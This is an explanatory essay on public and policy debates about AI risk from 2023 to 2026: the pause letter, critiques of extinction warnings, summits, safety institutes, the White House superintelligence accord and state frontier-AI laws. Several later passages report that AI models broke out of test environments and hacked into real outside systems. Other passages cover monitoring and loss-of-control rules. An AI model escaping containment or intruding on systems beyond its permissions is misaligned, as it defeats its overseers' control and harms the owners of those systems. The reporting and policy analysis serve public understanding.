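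The Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) likewise responded to Hinton and the pause letter by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June, a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while others are left out. The editorial called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand.

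*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on fast.ai's website, raised another objection. It argued that if company leaders really thought their present systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If they did not think so, the danger was less urgent than a pandemic, a nuclear threat from Russia's war in Ukraine or climate change, which the statement does not mention. A signer could consistently believe that the danger was some years away but would take years to prevent. A company leader could also answer, as Altman had in 2015, that rivals would carry on regardless. Critics distrusted both answers because either one leaves the leader free to keep building.

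Many critics suspected that the AI companies wanted favourable rules. Two weeks before signing the extinction statement, Altman had told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models. A licence costs a large company little but may keep a small one out of the market. The investor Marc Andreessen warned that such regulation could create "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" (Fortune, 2023). He invests in startups, which would have had to bear the cost, though his warning could still be correct.

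This suspicion does not fit the pause letter well, because the leading companies would have lost six months and those behind them would have gained. Musk had registered a new AI company less than three weeks before he signed, and his foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The suspicion fits the extinction statement better, since its signers risked nothing and it made their products sound powerful. But in May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring companies to get approval before releasing models would be disastrous. If he had planned to use licensing to shut out competitors, he had given up the plan by then. A simpler explanation is that companies favour rules while they are popular and distant, and oppose them when they might take effect.

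Some people thought the institute had asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt, and he argued that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

### How small a risk is worth attention

The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that *Nature*'s editors made a common mistake when their editorial dismissed the warnings of leading scientists without showing that the danger was improbable enough to ignore. In ordinary safety work, he argues, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. A hospital, for example, accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Price is not neutral, since he signed the pause letter and co-founded a research centre on existential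 risk at Cambridge.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned for hours that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

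The principle follows from a simple product:

expected deaths = probability × number of people at risk

The engineers estimated a 1 in 100 chance of disaster for each shuttle launch, which with seven people aboard means 0.07 expected deaths. Price suggests the accident rate of airliners, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for the risk from AI. With eight billion people at risk, even that probability means 800 expected deaths. The probability of extinction would have to be about 1 in 114 billion to match the expected deaths from a shuttle launch.

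Nobody can show that a new technology is that safe, so the principle seems to forbid almost anything for which somebody can imagine a large enough disaster. Price considers this objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He answers that people have to rely on experts to sort serious warnings from fanciful ones, and that the probabilities AI researchers give are very far from tiny. He accepts that these are judgements, not measured frequencies, but says the same was true of the shuttle. The comparison is not exact, because the shuttle engineers had designed the seals that worried them and had seen how cold affected them, whereas in 2023 nobody had built the machines that Hinton feared.

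Price makes a good case that *Nature*'s editors had no grounds for dismissing the warnings, but he does less to answer their other claim, that the warnings do harm. If the bar for looking into a risk is low, people have reason to look into this one, and doing so does little harm if they can worry about two things at once. Price thinks they can. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan agree, and add that solving today's problems could help to prevent extinction later. Researchers can test whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

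### Testing the distraction argument

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether narratives about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how large their impact would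 be.

If the distraction argument held for these readers, headlines about extinction would lower their ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The results below are relative to the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | *p* | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
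| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Here *p* is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers also corrected *p* for the number of tests.

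Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of these is statistically significant after the correction. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, just misses the usual threshold after correction. It did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. A simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, small enough to be due to chance. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, as intended. In the third study, people in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

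This is good evidence against the claim that a few frightening headlines make the public forget present harms. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, because participants read five headlines and answered immediately.

The experiments also do not test the version of the argument that Crawford and Calo and their successors cared about most, which concerns money and time. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, but a committee that has 20 hours for hearings on AI and spends 5 of them on extinction has 15 left for everything else, however worried its members are about bias. But concern about extinction might be the reason the committee set aside 20 hours for AI at all. To find out, researchers would have to compare budgets and timetables with what they would otherwise have been, which they cannot do with a survey of the public.

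In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, make the argument about resources in full. They note that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety research, and that one of its fellowships had placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators in charge of the Senate's work on AI policy. They also expect distraction because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations gives a number that no present injustice can match, so they think a longtermist can never treat extinction risk and present injustice as comparable.

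That is a fair criticism of some effective altruists, but Price's argument depends only on the people alive now. Müller and Spielkamp also describe a slower route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat. This route also deserves scrutiny under Price's principle.

Their examples show influence more clearly than they show money or attention being drawn away from other AI problems. Donors who care about extinction might otherwise have spent the $336 million on malaria nets or animal welfare rather than on audits of hiring software. Only one of the Senate's nine forums on AI in late 2023 was mainly about catastrophe, and the others dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. This does not rule out distraction elsewhere, and the forums produced few laws on any of these subjects.

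### From a pause to a prohibition

The laboratories kept training larger models without pausing, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares told NPR that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI, The Public's Radio reported.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a new statement, which has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures. (The institute's website dates the text a month earlier.) Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations; Prince Harry; and several religious leaders. The preamble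 mentions lost jobs and freedoms and threats to national security as well as extinction.

The ban has no end date, which makes it much stricter than the pause. It would also take effect later, because the pause letter set its limit at the best model of its day, while the new statement restricts a kind of system that did not yet exist. Companies could accept the ban in principle and still keep improving their models for years, with nobody sure when they had reached the limit. The requirement for broad scientific agreement would be hard to meet and might make the ban permanent, since Hinton and LeCun had argued in public for more than two years without moving closer. Supporters might reply that nobody should build such a system while scientists disagree this much about the danger.

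### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2023 the best-known warnings came from professors, executives and former employees of AI companies. By the summer of 2026 many current employees had joined them. In July more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies suspended some tests while they improved monitoring.

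On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither it nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Unlike most earlier critics, who had worked on safety, Coxon had spent about three years making models more capable. He told TIME he left because progress was speeding up and was "not under control". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here", according to Fortune (2026).

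Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, and that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. His resignation answers the suspicion that such warnings are marketing better than anything the executives offered in 2023, because it cost him money. Together with the petition and Hubinger's reply, it makes it hard to maintain that the companies' staff only pretend to be afraid, though it does not show that they are right. They see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also work among colleagues who share their assumptions.

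X counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post within two days, far more attention than earlier resignations had received, although a view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference from Hinton's departure partly to timing. In 2023 Hinton had to persuade people on his own, whereas by the spring of 2026 polls showed that most Americans opposed new data centres, so Coxon's audience was already angry with the industry. If that is right, many people who shared his warning may have cared more about electricity bills than about extinction.

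Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, objected that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, however, Coxon wanted the leading American laboratories to agree on the pace of development, and thought a temporary halt to improving models' abilities might be necessary in extreme circumstances. The institute had asked for something similar in 2023, and both proposals required companies to trust or check one another. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives were now urging governments, rivals and other institutions to impose the restraint that no company would risk alone. TIME's *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), published a week after the resignation, described the industry's alarm and its struggle to turn warnings into action.

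The alliances had also become more complicated. In 2023, Schneier could still divide the debate in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* into people worried about the far future, people worried about present harms, and people who thought mainly of profit or national security. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue's 2026 guide for NPR, presents a range of competing voices and pictures Timnit Gebru, Dario Amodei, Hinton, Bannon and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, among others. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren have even supported the same AI bill. People who want to restrain the companies can now find allies in both parties, but a coalition that includes Bannon and Warren may agree on little else.

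### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading companies, slowed down a little. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Its smaller-scale research continues.

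In December the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the 42-day delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate depends on the assumptions of a model of AI progress. The effect might be much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models and use those ideas when training starts, and because OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories have not stopped at all. The pause letter had asked all leading developers to stop at the same time, for about four times as long.

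## The Bletchley summit and how governments used and dropped the word safety

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published experts' one-sentence warning about extinction, the British government announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government's announcement, cited the warning, but officials had other reasons too. They had already set up an AI taskforce with £100 million, and in May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Officials also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and pointed out that a country outside the European Union could act faster.

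In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that October, Sunak (2023) argued that only the companies that built AI models were testing their safety, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He quoted the extinction statement but told the public not to lose sleep over the risk, since some experts thought such a disaster would never happen. He wanted to prepare anyway because the consequences would be so serious. But he would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. He proposed to learn more first, through the summit, an international scientific report and a government institute that would test models.

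### What the governments signed

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration. New Zealand joined a year later.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers both senses of AI safety but gives more weight to the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning mainly general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. The governments recognised that fairness, bias, privacy and human rights needed attention, and welcomed other international bodies' work on them. With frontier AI, they feared deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though they did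 not mention extinction. Their joint agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and develop national policies to deal with them.

The declaration was not binding. The most practical agreement came on the second day, when a smaller group backed government testing of new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but not China.

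According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants suggested that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, and that AI used in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Several thought voluntary promises would eventually have to become law. The participants left these questions to later summits.

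### The people who were not invited

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that it was "a missed opportunity". The signatories included the British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla. As Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building frontier systems helped to shape the rules. Their examples of those affected were people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan, the targets of biometric surveillance and predictive policing, and artists and small businesses squeezed out by large companies.

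This is a stronger case of distraction than the opinion experiments could test, because places at a summit are limited. Verdict reported that the organisers planned to invite only 100 people because of the size of the venue. Giving a seat to a technology executive therefore left one fewer for union officials. Work was not on the formal agenda either, according to *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023), a commentary from the Institute for the Future of Work.

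But the summit also drew attention to the critics. In a speech away from Bletchley, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets her question as "safety for whom?" He calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. Because the term is so loose, a government can also change its priorities and keep using it.

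### The British and American institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. In a foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the responsible minister called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The institute describes its three functions as testing advanced models before and after release, carrying out and funding basic safety research, and sharing information with other governments, companies and academics. Sunak had promised that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

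Harris announced the American institute during her visit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. Its staff were to develop tests for dangerous abilities and guidance on labelling machine-made content and reducing discrimination. President Biden's order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, issued two days earlier, was similarly broad. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs among the order's subjects.

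Neither institute could block a release or demand access to a model. Both depended on agreements with the companies, such as those the American institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Title | What the hosts emphasised | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks at the frontier | A declaration and a plan for testing |
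| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety promises by 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | AI in the public interest, jobs, investment | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "People, planet and progress" | A voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits |

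The companies at Seoul promised to define what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below it. This was the closest the summits came to the stricter ideas at Bletchley, but each company chose its own threshold.

France presented the Paris summit as a move from discussing danger to acting on a wider range of subjects, including the environment and the future of work. Critics of Bletchley had asked for much of this, but now people worried about the most advanced AI felt neglected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a "missed opportunity" too. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports that Britain, which had started the series of summits, refused to sign the Paris text because it lacked "practical clarity".

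India, the first developing country to host the summit, wanted the discussion to focus on measurable benefits, particularly for poorer countries. One of the seven working groups still dealt with safety.

These titles are weaker evidence of changing priorities than they look, because a different government chose each one. India, for example, had never promised to share Sunak's concerns. A country renaming its own institution is stronger evidence.

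### The institutes lose the word

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* adds that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and announces an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government was therefore seeking business from a company whose models its institute tested.

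Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but his department said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether any other body would take over the work. Computing's reporter saw the change, together with the refusal in Paris, as a sign that Britain was following the United States towards growth without regulation.

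Kyle was largely right about the testing. In its first-year review, the AI Safety Institute had already named cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse and autonomous agents among its main targets. It also continued to address the risk of losing control of AI, launching a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. The institute therefore kept most of its work on AI safety in the narrow sense, but Kyle's department withdrew Sunak's promise of work on bias, which was part of the broad sense.

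The United States went further. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

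Lutnick still wanted the centre to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and he also told it to examine foreign systems. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People who wanted government testing had some reason to be reassured, but those who wanted the government to study discrimination had lost official support in both countries within five months.

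### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that Sunak proposed has kept "safety" in its title. He was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit and the first full edition in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The experts assess evidence about general-purpose AI but do not recommend particular policies.

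The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. This focus changed which subjects have their own sections.

| Group of risks | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | The same four, with fake content now grouped with other criminal uses |
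| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

"Human autonomy" covers people who rely on AI so much that they don't think for themselves, and people who become attached to AI companions. This edition added a harm that had become prominent since ChatGPT, but it no longer gave bias, copyright and privacy their own sections. Britain had removed bias from its institute's remit a year earlier. Bengio told TIME that the American government did not back this edition.

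Roel Dobbe, who had criticised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Deborah Raji, objected to the first edition within a week. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that the edition treats safety as a property of a model, when it belongs to the whole arrangement of software, people, rules and surroundings in which the model operates. Dobbe draws on system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in aircraft and other complex systems.

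His main criticism is that the writers confuse safety with reliability. A face-recognition program can work perfectly for a government that uses it to persecute a minority, so a reliable component can be part of a dangerous system. An airline can also fly safely with an unreliable weather model, because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Improving the model may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent harm.

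The text supports Dobbe on definitions and remedies. It defines the safety of an AI system mainly as "avoiding harmful outputs", and its chapter on managing risk deals primarily with technical methods. Its account of causes is broader. It discusses the competitive pressure on companies and how much less governments know than developers do, and it defines system safety to include "organisational structures, and human factors". It also covers job losses and market concentration, which are not faults in a model's output. Dobbe acknowledges several of these passages but thinks the main conclusions do not reflect them.

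The second edition covers a narrower range of harms than the first, but it partly meets his objection by covering a broader range of remedies. Its chapters on managing risk discuss institutional obstacles, companies' risk-management practices and ways to make society more resilient, alongside technical safeguards.

Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron is harder to accept, because a developer can make a model less likely to help build a weapon even if nobody can certify it for every possible use. The break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026 show why both the model's behavior and the developer's oversight matter, since the models' persistence and OpenAI's slow detection both contributed.

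### Washington returns to safety

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful AI models, fifteen months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. The main cause was the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the draft order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June.

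Under that order, companies can voluntarily give the government early access to some frontier models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and calls the order's logic "structurally identical" to that of the review Trump had abolished. The order concerns cybersecurity, so it revived only a small part of Biden's programme. It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, notes that in June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from public access. It adds that officials reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary reviews in August but did not publish it.

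Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without anyone intending it.

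The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who also signed, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu also notes that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If that report is correct, the board committee may matter more than the internal team, since OpenAI already had employees who noticed the danger.

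On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI, promised to set up in-house safety teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The companies choose and pay their auditors under the accord, whereas Sunak had wanted governments to test models so that companies would not assess their own.

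The administration that had removed "safety" from its institute's name now used the word for its main agreement with the industry. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", arguing that the technology far exceeds what people envisioned when they coined the older term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition is broad enough to include spam filters. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and several federal websites use both terms. The change may also confuse arguments about risk. When Senator Bernie Sanders called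 in December for a ban on superintelligence, he meant machines that far exceed people, but under the new federal definition his proposal would ban all AI.

### The state laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to take precautions against mass casualties and very costly damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by where people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and took effect in January 2026.

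SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. Large developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, protect employees who raise concerns and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out autonomously, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

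The high threshold for reporting limits what the state learns. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. If a model quietly broke into another company's computers, its developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The White House accord specifically mentions this kind of break-in but does not require anyone to report it.

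New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of these companies' revenue, so embarrassment may deter them more. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, a year after the accord's auditors should have started work, but companies cannot abandon them when their priorities change.

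All three states aim these laws at rare disasters. A hiring program that rejects thousands of good applicants does not cross California's threshold, because no single incident kills anyone or costs a billion dollars. The laws also do not protect artists whose work trained a model or teenagers who depend on a chatbot. The White House accord focuses on similar dangers, and its four layers of control do not cover jobs, copyright or discrimination.

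Legislators have dealt with some of these harms separately. A 2025 California law, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, but xAI sued to overturn it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that by June 2026 the federal Department of Justice had intervened in that lawsuit, following an order from Trump on a national framework for AI.
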